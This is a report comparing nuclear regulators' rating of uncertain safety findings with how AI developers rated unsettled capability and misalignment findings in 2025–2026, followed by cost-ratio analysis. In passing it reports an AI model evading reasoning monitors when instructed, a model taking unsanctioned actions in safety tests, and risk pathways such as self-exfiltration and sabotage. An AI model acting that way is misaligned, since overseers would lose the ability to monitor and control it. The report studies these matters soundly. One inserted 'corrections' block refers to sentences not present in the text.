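# Should uncertain AI safety findings be rated for the worst case?

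## How safety findings are rated, and what a worst-case rating is

A safety finding is an observed weakness or a test result that bears on whether something is safe. For example, a reactor inspector might notice an unsealed pipe in a flood wall, or an evaluator might get an AI model to give real help with a dangerous task. Someone then rates how serious the finding is, and how much scrutiny or protection follows depends on that rating.

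Raters often have to rate a finding before anyone can estimate the danger well. They can use the most reasonable estimate, or deliberately rate higher because they think some mistakes are much worse than others. Both approaches produce errors, either missed hazards, where the rating is too low for the true danger, or false alarms, where it is too high. The choice matters especially in AI safety because some of the harms people in the field worry about would be enormous and irreversible.

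Nuclear power has the most developed system for rating findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has rated findings with its Significance Determination Process since 2000.

### The four colours

Under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), a finding starts with something the plant's operator did badly. If a pump breaks because of a poor maintenance procedure, the finding is the procedure, not the broken pump. Staff then estimate how much the resulting condition raised the plant's core-damage frequency above its normal level. This frequency is the expected number of accidents per year in which the reactor fuel overheats and breaks apart. The size of the increase determines the finding's colour.

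| Colour | Added core-damage frequency per reactor-year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 10⁻⁶ | Very low significance; performance is acceptable |
| White | above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Low significance; acceptable, but outside the normal range of risk |
| Yellow | above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Moderate significance; still acceptable, with a significant loss of safety margin |
| Red | above 10⁻⁴ | High significance; the loss of safety margin may be unacceptable |

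An increase of 10⁻⁶ means one extra core-damage accident per million years of reactor operation. A parallel scale, with limits ten times lower, covers large early releases of radioactivity. Some findings, such as those about emergency planning, can't readily be expressed as a change in core-damage risk, so the staff rate them using qualitative criteria.

Duration matters as much as severity. In its *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021), the NRC averages the raised and normal frequencies over the year, so a short-lived fault counts for less. In an invented example, a plant has a normal core-damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and a fault raises it to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ while it lasts. If the fault lasts all year, the increase is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and the finding is Red. If it lasts three months, the increase is 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is Yellow. If it lasts one week, the increase is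 about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is White. An analyst who cannot tell when a valve stuck may therefore be unsure whether the finding is White, Yellow or Red, even with a perfect model of what a stuck valve does.

An inspector assesses the finding first. If it might be more serious than Green, a panel of NRC managers reviews it and issues a preliminary colour. The operator can respond in writing or at a public conference before the panel decides the final colour. The agency aims to finish within 255 days, and the operator may appeal.

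Operators must correct Green findings too, but higher colours also involve the regulator through the Action Matrix, a table of plant performance whose main columns run from "Licensee Response" to "Unacceptable Performance" (NRC, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, 2026). The NRC rewrote the entry criteria for three of the columns in May 2026 (NRC, *Change Notice 26-022*, 2026). As performance worsens, the agency adds inspections and management meetings, and it can order a shutdown. Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, reported that five reactors were in the second category for 2025 and would each get additional inspection.

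The NRC wants these ratings to be realistic. Engineers call an assumption "conservative" when it errs on the side of assuming more danger, and the NRC tells its staff that their judgements should be "not purposefully biased in a conservative manner" just because of uncertainties that could raise or lower the estimate. Staff also may not make one factor too pessimistic to balance another that they suspect is too optimistic, and they must justify any colour above Green. Each of the two middle bands spans a factor of ten, which leaves room for moderate errors. The agency accepts more leftover uncertainty here than it would in a licensing decision, because a finding concerns a past lapse that the operator has usually fixed already, while a licensing decision can affect the plant for the rest of its life.

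### Rating without a usable model

Sometimes the calculation can't be done reliably, either because no tool exists for that kind of fault or because the frequency of the triggering event is so poorly known that a small change in one guess would change the finding's colour. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* (Appendix M, October 2024 version) covers these cases. Staff may not use it just because the ordinary method gave a colour that looks too high or too low. A management panel must agree that it is the right tool, unless another part of the manual calls for its use.

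Staff begin with an initial evaluation to rule out colours. They make "reasonably conservative assumptions", such as that the plant's workers would do little or nothing to recover from the problem, and they use deliberately high default values for human error. They also record which assumptions most affect the result, how much it shifts when those assumptions change, and what information they lack. If the finding comes out Green even under these assumptions, staff rate it Green and stop the evaluation.

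If it might be worse than Green, staff go on to consider six attributes:

- defence in depth, meaning how far the fault weakened the separate layers of protection, such as backup equipment, physical barriers and emergency plans;
- safety margin, the spare capacity that the designers built in;
- extent of condition, or whether the fault touched one component or many;
- degree of degradation;
- exposure time;
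- recovery actions, meaning what people at the plant could have done about it.

Staff can also consider further circumstances, but they should ask whether other decision makers would be likely to cite the same ones. The managers then weigh everything together and choose a colour, without using a formula to combine the attributes.

In this procedure, conservative assumptions can only rule out colours, starting with the most severe. Suppose they eliminate Red and leave Green, White and Yellow. A rater following a worst-case rule would assign Yellow. Under Appendix M, managers continue the evaluation and may choose any of the three. At this stage they also consider the recovery actions that staff ignored during the screening, which can lower the rating. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* cautions that anyone who uses the initial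 evaluation as an anchor for the later discussion should allow for the biases that went into it.

The same guidance warns that in a complex system it can be hard to know which assumptions are conservative. An assumption that appears to maximise the danger may do so only among similar assumptions, and a very different one may imply greater danger. So a rater who intends to rate for the worst case may still miss it.

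A flooding case at Arkansas Nuclear One, a plant with two reactors, illustrates how Appendix M works in practice. NRC inspectors found unsealed openings and other defects in the barriers meant to keep floodwater away from safety equipment. The operator, Entergy, calculated that external flooding added 7.99 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the core-damage frequency of Unit 1, and that external and internal flooding together added 1.36 × 10⁻⁶ per year for Unit 2. Those figures would have meant a Green rating for Unit 1 and a White rating for Unit 2. The NRC rated the finding Yellow for both units in its decision letter, *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2015).

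It had two reasons. The frequency of an extreme flood was too uncertain for a calculated number to settle the matter. Inspectors also checked the recovery measures Entergy was counting on, including sandbags, a temporary flood barrier and a portable pump, and found them unworkable or more complicated than Entergy had said.

The NRC's decision was probably less precautionary than the numbers might suggest. Yellow begins at 10⁻⁵, more than twelve times Entergy's figure for Unit 1, so the decision could be read as precaution with a technical justification added. But the NRC still gave Entergy partial credit for recovery, which a strict worst-case rating would have withheld, and it based part of its case on what inspectors saw on site. When the numbers can't settle a rating, outsiders have no easy way to measure how much deliberate caution went into a panel's judgement.

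### What a bounding analysis can establish

The agency's fullest treatment of uncertainty is NUREG-1855, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, is a model that traces the chains of equipment failures and human errors that lead to core damage and assigns a probability to each link. The model already includes the randomness of events. The report deals with what the analysts themselves do not know, which it divides into three kinds.

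Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the exact value of a number, such as how often a valve fails to open. Analysts put a probability distribution over the possible values and carry it through the model. Model uncertainty arises when experts have several defensible ways to represent something, such as how a pump's seals behave after cooling stops. Analysts try the alternatives and see whether the decision changes. Completeness uncertainty comes from whatever the model leaves out. Some omissions are known, as when a plant has no earthquake analysis. Others are things nobody has thought of, which no calculation can cover, so the NRC relies on safety margins, layers of defence and continued monitoring for those.

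Analysts use bounding analysis for known omissions. They calculate the risk with deliberately unfavourable assumptions to show that the true risk is no higher than the result. For a fire, the analyst might assume that any fire in a room destroys everything in it and that the sprinklers do nothing. Drouin and colleagues require a bounding analysis to take the worst credible outcome and also put an upper limit on its likelihood. If only one of the two is at its limit, they class the analysis as conservative rather than bounding. For human error, a conservative analyst picks a high probability of a mistake, while a bounding analyst sets it to 1.

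If the risk is negligible even under bounding assumptions, the analyst can drop the item. If it is not, the assumptions alone may have produced the high figure, so the analyst moves to more realistic ones. Drouin and colleagues add that conservative estimates exaggerate some contributors to risk and can mask others that matter.

The NRC generally uses the mean of the distribution for the main comparison with its limits. Distributions of accident frequency tend to have a long tail on the dangerous side, which raises the mean to about the 70th to 80th percentile in typical reactor models. The mean weights bad possibilities by their probability and adds no further margin. When operators apply to change a plant, NRC reviewers also look at the 95th percentile, but they give the mean the most weight.

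### Three meanings of "worst case"

"Worst case" has at least three meanings, and arguments about it often go wrong because people are using different ones.

The *worst imaginable* case is any terrible outcome someone can describe, however little evidence supports it. People can imagine a way for nearly any reactor fault to end in a meltdown, so a rater who used this standard would give nearly every finding the top level.

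The *worst not ruled out* is the highest level that the evidence has failed to exclude. From here on, a worst-case rating means a rating at that level. The rating can change with evidence, because a good test can rule out a level, but it also depends on how much evidence is required to rule one out. Drouin and colleagues address this by requiring an outcome to be "credible", meaning that relevant experts can believe it and it has a sound technical basis.

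A *high percentile* is a value near the top of a probability distribution, such as one that the true risk has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding. Finding it requires a distribution. Drouin and colleagues remark that a bounding value may correspond to a 95th or 98th percentile, but they decline to define bounding analysis that way because checking the percentile would require the best-estimate analysis that the analyst was trying to avoid.

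An invented example shows how far these can differ. The added core-damage frequency from some fault has a median of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) wide enough to put the mean at the 75th percentile. The mean is then about 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is White, and the 95th percentile is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, which is Yellow. There is roughly one chance in 200 that the true value is Red, and one in five that it is Green. The worst-case rating depends on whether a half-percent chance is small enough to rule out Red. Someone who thinks it is will rate the fault Yellow, while someone who wants more assurance will use the same evidence to rate it Red, two colours above the rating based on the mean.

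The best-estimate rating here is White, the level that matches the most reasonable estimate of the risk, with no deliberate margin. Upward bias means deliberately rating a finding above that level. Rating by the 95th percentile is a moderate form of upward bias, and rating for the worst case is the extreme form. A rater gives a precautionary rating when they could not rule out a level but have not shown that the finding reaches it.

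This example had probabilities, but many real cases have none that people can estimate. Such cases involve uncertainty in the strict sense, while "risk" is the term for cases where people can estimate the probabilities. Engineers use the words differently. Their "parameter uncertainty" is mostly risk in the strict sense, because they can put a distribution on it, though hazards that nobody has thought of are uncertainty by any definition. A high percentile makes sense only under risk. The worst outcome not ruled out can still be used under uncertainty, which is a large part of its appeal.

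Irreversible harm is also distinct from catastrophic harm. Harm is irreversible if people cannot undo it without unacceptable sacrifice. Catastrophic harm, such as the death of a large part of a population, is far greater in scale than ordinary losses. The extinction of an obscure beetle is irreversible but not catastrophic in this sense. A financial collapse may be catastrophic for a country that still recovers within a generation. Human extinction would be both. Arguments for a high rating sometimes depend on one property but are persuasive because of the other.

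### The question for AI

A reactor analyst starts with an agreed bad outcome, decades of records on pumps and valves, and a normal level of risk to measure from. Someone evaluating an AI model has no real equivalent of these. A test may show that the model can help a novice through part of a hazardous procedure, but not how many disasters per year that adds, and the model may be only months old. The NRC tolerates leftover uncertainty because the lapse being rated is usually over. That reason often doesn't apply to an AI finding, which tends to concern a system that people are about to release or are already using.

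When the evidence leaves several levels open and the highest involves irreversible or catastrophic harm, a rater could assign that highest level, the best estimate, or something in between. Some AI developers have already given precautionary ratings in this position. The question is whether they were right to, and how general the practice should be. The nuclear procedure offers only partial guidance, because after its conservative screen the NRC can consider what it knows about margins, layers of defence and recovery, and AI evaluators may know much less about these.

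**Corrections to the section above.** Three sentences need replacing:

- In the Arkansas paragraph, the sentence that begins "I think the better reading" should read: "A more modest reading fits the letter better: the NRC still gave Entergy partial credit for recovery, which a strict worst-case rating would have withheld, and part of its case rested on what inspectors saw on site."
- "In its NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021)" should begin "In the".
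- "In its NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria*" should begin "In the".

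## How AI developers have rated findings they could not settle

AI developers have no accident frequency to calculate, so they mostly ask whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Sometimes the tests don't settle whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each faced this several times between May 2025 and November 2026, and they usually chose the higher rating.

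### The two companies' scales

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and, above it, Critical. A High model would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model would open a route to such harm that has no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before release. Critical models also need them during development, and the April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

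OpenAI takes some precautions before rating a model. It tests versions that rarely refuse requests and treats the results as a lower bound on what users might eventually get the model to do. It also starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. But it has no general rule that a model is presumed to have crossed a threshold until someone rules that out. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that more research is needed.

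Anthropic's scale has changed. From 2023 it sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes ASL-2 as including training against harmful answers and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. ASL-3 adds classifiers that screen conversations in real time, rewards for people who find ways around them, and stronger protection against model theft. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published periodic risk reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which it rates each catastrophic risk in words such as "very low" or "low".

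### Biology in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The threshold for these safeguards was whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a biological, chemical or similar weapon. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this, but said it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models. Test scores alone could not settle the question, because a model can do very well on biology questions without being able to guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

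Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4 at ASL-3 and left the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. It thought its evidence was good enough to rule out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4, so ASL-3 was the highest level still possible. This was a worst-case rating as this report uses the term, even though it raised Opus 4 by only one level.

OpenAI was in a similar position a few weeks later. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching High in biology, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI said then that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the test for High. People can easily come to remember a precautionary rating as a measured one, and by December some accounts had left out OpenAI's qualification. In *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity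 risk, company says*, Axios wrote simply that the agent "did indeed rate 'high'".

Neither case has been clearly resolved in public. Anthropic reported in February that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 has high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, but that is little evidence of what Opus 4 could do nine months earlier.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the ASL-3 classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. The gap covered about 50,000 people. Anthropic later had a Claude model scan every message they had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

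Anthropic then corrected its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". The earlier rating had been too low, and precaution had little to do with the change. Rating Opus 4's abilities for the worst case had not protected against a mistaken belief about where the filters were running.

### Cybersecurity, from High to Critical

In December 2025 OpenAI applied a rating to unfinished models. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker has to retrieve hidden data, had risen from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and told Axios that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'high'", but it didn't say when the first High model would arrive.

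OpenAI released the first model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By August it was describing GPT-5.6 Sol more firmly, as having been evaluated and assessed at High. The December decision looks good as a planning assumption, since OpenAI had about two months to prepare before the February release. But it can't count as a correct rating of the models released in between, because it was never about any particular model.

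In early August 2026, OpenAI spent a few days testing an unreleased model called Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model was Critical, the highest level on its scale. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

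OpenAI acted without waiting for a firmer answer. It isolated the testing environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and tightened protection of the model. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including the model's written reasoning.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the new evidence. Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better than its predecessor on this test, during which it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened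 browser and took over the underlying computer. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control.

Among these cases, this is the best confirmation of a precautionary rating, because the new tests measured something close to what the threshold describes. Generalizing from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems still took some judgement, and OpenAI was checking its own rating.

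The top rating delayed Astra, but OpenAI still released it on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Part of the delay came from OpenAI pausing some training for two weeks after a security incident that summer. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the most advanced features would go to a small group of testers first, which would hinder some legitimate defensive work.

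The monitors were a weaker safeguard than they sounded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. It also reported that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions. But the protection a Critical rating gives depends on the response to it, and monitoring, which was part of that response, had become less reliable as the model improved.

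### A step from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic used upward bias most clearly in rating misalignment, which roughly means a model acting on aims or reasoning that its developers would reject. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' claims about them, records in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic had called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible". Anthropic used the same words for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in August it raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

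Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its rating on eight numbered claims. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains how they fit together. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or secretly undermining safety research. It treats the risk from each type of misalignment as the product of three quantities: how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would cause, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. Much of the argument depends on the first claim, that current models are unlikely to be able to reason, plan and act against their developers without leaving signs. If that claim is wrong, the absence of warning signs is much weaker evidence of safety.

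Anthropic thought these arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as The Next Web quoted it, but chose "low" because of recent incidents of models behaving badly during cybersecurity tests. Those incidents were new evidence, so The Next Web was not quite right to conclude that the higher rating reflected uncertainty and no new evidence. The incidents hadn't disproved any particular step of the argument, but they gave Anthropic reason to trust it less as a whole. Anthropic also hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of one incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute.

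Senior people had argued on both sides of the decision, according to an instance of Claude that Anthropic had asked to check the draft against internal records.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the step in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He wrote that even if he had accepted all the claims, he would have wanted "low" because the model of the risk was so uncertain. He also noticed that Claim 8 puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low". If that risk is part of the total, the total can't be "very low", so Anthropic's own argument already supported the higher rating, which makes the step look less precautionary. Anthropic may have meant "very low" to cover only accidental misalignment. Verbal labels make this hard to settle, which is a drawback when the dispute is over a single step.

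The change also had less practical effect than a capability threshold would, because "Low" is a summary judgement with no fixed set of safeguards attached. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

METR published its reply in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as their best guess. Unlike Anthropic, they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left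 out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

If METR is right, "low" was a reasonable best estimate but clearly not a worst-case rating, because the method might have missed a higher risk. A strict worst-case rater would have had to rate the risk above "low", and perhaps well above it, since a test that can't detect "moderate" risk may not detect "high" risk either.

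### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has treated the automation of AI research differently. One of its older thresholds, AI R&D-4, required a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote on its policy page that ruling the threshold out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). Instead of rating upward, the company kept the lower rating as its best estimate and published a report on sabotage risk, which was much of the work that the higher rating would have required.

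Anthropic's February risk report rated the danger from automated research "very low" on limited evidence. Most of the company's tests no longer distinguished between strong models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

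Anthropic later replaced the threshold with one based on the speed of progress. One main way to meet it is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speedup. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's position changed. In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that the figures in the report's private version implied a factor of 1.97.

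No one can measure AI progress to within a few hundredths, so this judgement could almost as easily have gone the other way. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but called it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In the same August report, Anthropic had rated misalignment above its best estimate but left the research threshold at its best estimate, although the threshold was arguably the closer case.

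On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. The threshold applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

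Anthropic said that it expected the doubling, which is a best estimate of the near future, so this wasn't quite a precautionary rating. A precautionary rating would have rested on a failure to rule the doubling out. Zinner gives a good reason for allowing such forecasts. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research that produced it is over.

However, outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did find that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative,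 including forecasts for future models, because that evidence might help competitors.

The rating triggers plans to record critical development work, watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and AI systems, and assess alignment systematically. Anthropic also has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

### Why these cases don't give an error rate

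| Case | Step | Levels above | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology, May 2025 | ASL-2 to ASL-3 | ASL-4, ruled out | Unresolved |
| ChatGPT Agent, biology, July 2025 | Below High to High | Critical | Unresolved |
| OpenAI's coming models, cybersecurity, December 2025 | Below High to High, for planning | Critical | First model treated as High in February 2026 |
| Astra, cybersecurity, August 2026 | High to Critical | None | OpenAI confirmed Critical within 25 days |
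| Anthropic's models, misalignment, August 2026 | "Very low" to "low" | Everything above "low" | METR agreed, but doubted the methods |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Not met to met | No higher level of this threshold | Too recent to check |

All of these ratings moved by one step. Only Astra reached the top of a scale with several levels, and it was already one step away. This is weak evidence that precautionary rating, as AI developers practise it, doesn't put every unclear finding at the highest level. The evidence is weak because the scales are so short. On a two-level scale, a moderate upward bias and a full worst-case rule will often give the same rating. They clearly give different ratings only in the misalignment case, where Anthropic chose the moderate one.

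None of the six ratings appears to have been lowered since. The closest thing to a reduction came in May 2026, when Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and it now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reported Anthropic's view that its models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic said it made the change because the new wording better tracks the danger it is worried about, which may be true. Mowshowitz, less charitably, expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Whatever the motive, redefining a level lets a developer avoid recording a false alarm.

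These cases can't show how often precautionary ratings turn out to be false alarms. Astra is the only one in which later tests of the same model confirmed the level. Even if nine in ten ratings were false alarms, the first one resolved would have a one in ten chance of being confirmed. If 45 percent were false alarms, five confirmations out of five would still occur about one time in twenty. That calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which they may not be, since they come from two companies whose models were all improving quickly.

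Rapid improvement also makes it hard to tell whether a rating was correct. If a developer rates a model High too early, a later model will probably reach High anyway, and the first rating will look correct even though the first model didn't warrant it. Developers have little reason to spend money on settling what the first model could do once the safeguards are in place and a newer model needs testing. The safeguards also make it harder to infer the model's abilities from how it is used. If nobody uses Claude Opus 4 to make a weapon, the model may have been too weak to help, the filters may have worked, or nobody capable may have tried.

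Missed hazards are even harder to count, because most would be among the models that developers rated below a threshold, and those models get less scrutiny afterwards. Anthropic found the gap in its biology filters only after eleven months, and METR could identify the 1.97 figure only because it had access to a private report.

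## When missing a danger costs more than a false alarm

A rater can be right to give precautionary ratings even when most of them are likely to be false alarms, as long as missing a hazard is sufficiently worse than raising a false alarm. How much worse it must be depends on how likely the hazard is to be real.

### How much upward bias a cost ratio supports

Let k be the cost of rating a finding one level too low, divided by the cost of rating it one level too high. Assume for now that costs grow evenly, so two levels too low costs 2k and two levels too high costs 2. Start at the lowest level and consider moving up by one. If the true level is higher than the current rating, the move saves k. Otherwise it costs 1. Write F for the probability that the true level is at or below the current rating. Moving up then reduces the expected loss when

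k(1 − F) > F, or equivalently F < k/(k + 1).

The rater should choose the lowest level at which the cumulative probability F reaches k/(k + 1), because that level minimizes expected loss.

Suppose a reactor finding has a 70 percent chance of being Green on the NRC's colour scale, 20 percent White, 8 percent Yellow and 2 percent Red. The cumulative probabilities are 70, 90, 98 and 100 percent. At k = 5, a White rating has a 70 percent chance of being one level too high, which contributes 0.7 to the expected loss. It also has an 8 percent chance of being one level too low and a 2 percent chance of being two levels too low, which together contribute 5 × (0.08 + 0.04) = 0.6. The total is 1.3. The same sum for each rating gives:

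| Rating | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.42 | 2.10 | 8.40 | 21.00 |
| White | 0.82 | 1.30 | 3.10 | 6.70 |
| Yellow | 1.62 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Red | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |

Green is best when k is below about 2.3, White from there to 9, Yellow from 9 to 49, and Red only above 49. At k = 50, Red barely beats Yellow.

So a small asymmetry is enough to justify some upward bias. Anyone who thinks a missed hazard is three times as bad as a false alarm should rate this finding above Green, even though it is probably Green. Rating for the worst case requires a much larger asymmetry. A rater who chooses Red is implicitly claiming that a missed hazard is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and others can question that claim. If the highest level has probability p, the ratio has to exceed (1 − p)/p, which is 9 when p is 10 percent, 99 when it is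 1 percent and 999 when it is 0.1 percent.

The same formula translates other cautious rules into cost ratios. Rating by the 95th percentile is equivalent to assuming k = 19. A worst-case rater who rules out a level once its probability falls below 1 percent acts as if k = 99. The standard for ruling out a level is therefore a judgement about how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm, though it can look like a technical matter.

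General advice to be careful does not specify the ratio. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises people who set limits on AI risk to "err on the side of safety" when data are scarce. That advice is consistent with both a ratio of 3, which makes this finding White, and a ratio of 300, which makes it Red.

### When costs don't grow evenly

The figure of 49 depends on the assumption that costs grow evenly. With the same probabilities, other assumptions give other thresholds for Red:

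| How the cost of an error grows with its size | Red is best when k exceeds |
|---|---|
| Not at all: every missed hazard costs k, every false alarm costs 1 | 4 |
| Evenly in both directions | 49 |
| With the square of the distance for missed hazards, evenly for false alarms | 49 |
| With the square of the distance in both directions | 209 |

If the size of an error makes no difference, worst-case rating is easy to justify. A Yellow rating is a false alarm 90 percent of the time, so moving to Red adds only 8 percentage points to the chance of a false alarm and removes the 2 percent chance of a missed hazard. This might be the situation of a regulator that responds the same way to every rating above Green. At the other extreme, the penalty grows with the square of the error in both directions, so rating a Green finding Red is nine times as bad as rating it White. OpenAI's 2025 framework was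 closer to this second case, since it required much more at Critical than at High.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in complex systems such as epidemics, the harm from acting late often multiplies, while the burden of acting early, such as by adding guardrails after interim test results, often just adds up. The third row is relevant to this argument, which is a good reason to leave Green sooner. If the harm from a missed hazard grows with the square of how many levels too low the rating is, White becomes best at a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2.3, and Yellow at 6.4 instead of 9. But the threshold for Red doesn't change, because a Yellow rating can be at most one level too low. So the argument supports a moderate upward bias better than it supports worst-case rating.

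The threshold for Red falls if underrating a Red finding by one level is worse than underrating a Yellow finding by one level. Suppose the harm from a one-level underrating rises tenfold with each true level, as accident frequency does on the NRC's scale. Rating a Red finding Yellow is then 100 times as harmful as rating a White finding Green, and Red is the best rating even if rating a White finding Green is only half as harmful as a false alarm.

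Averaging can already account for a missed danger being worse than a false alarm. If the four colours, from Green to Red, have typical accident frequencies of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, the probability-weighted mean is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC's usual method would therefore rate the finding Yellow without any added margin, even though it is most likely Green. A rater who raised it to Red because Red accidents are so much more frequent would be counting that frequency twice. This mistake is harder to spot with AI developers' levels, which have no numerical spacing.

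### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have argued about a version of this problem since the mid-twentieth century. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought about the problem in those terms.

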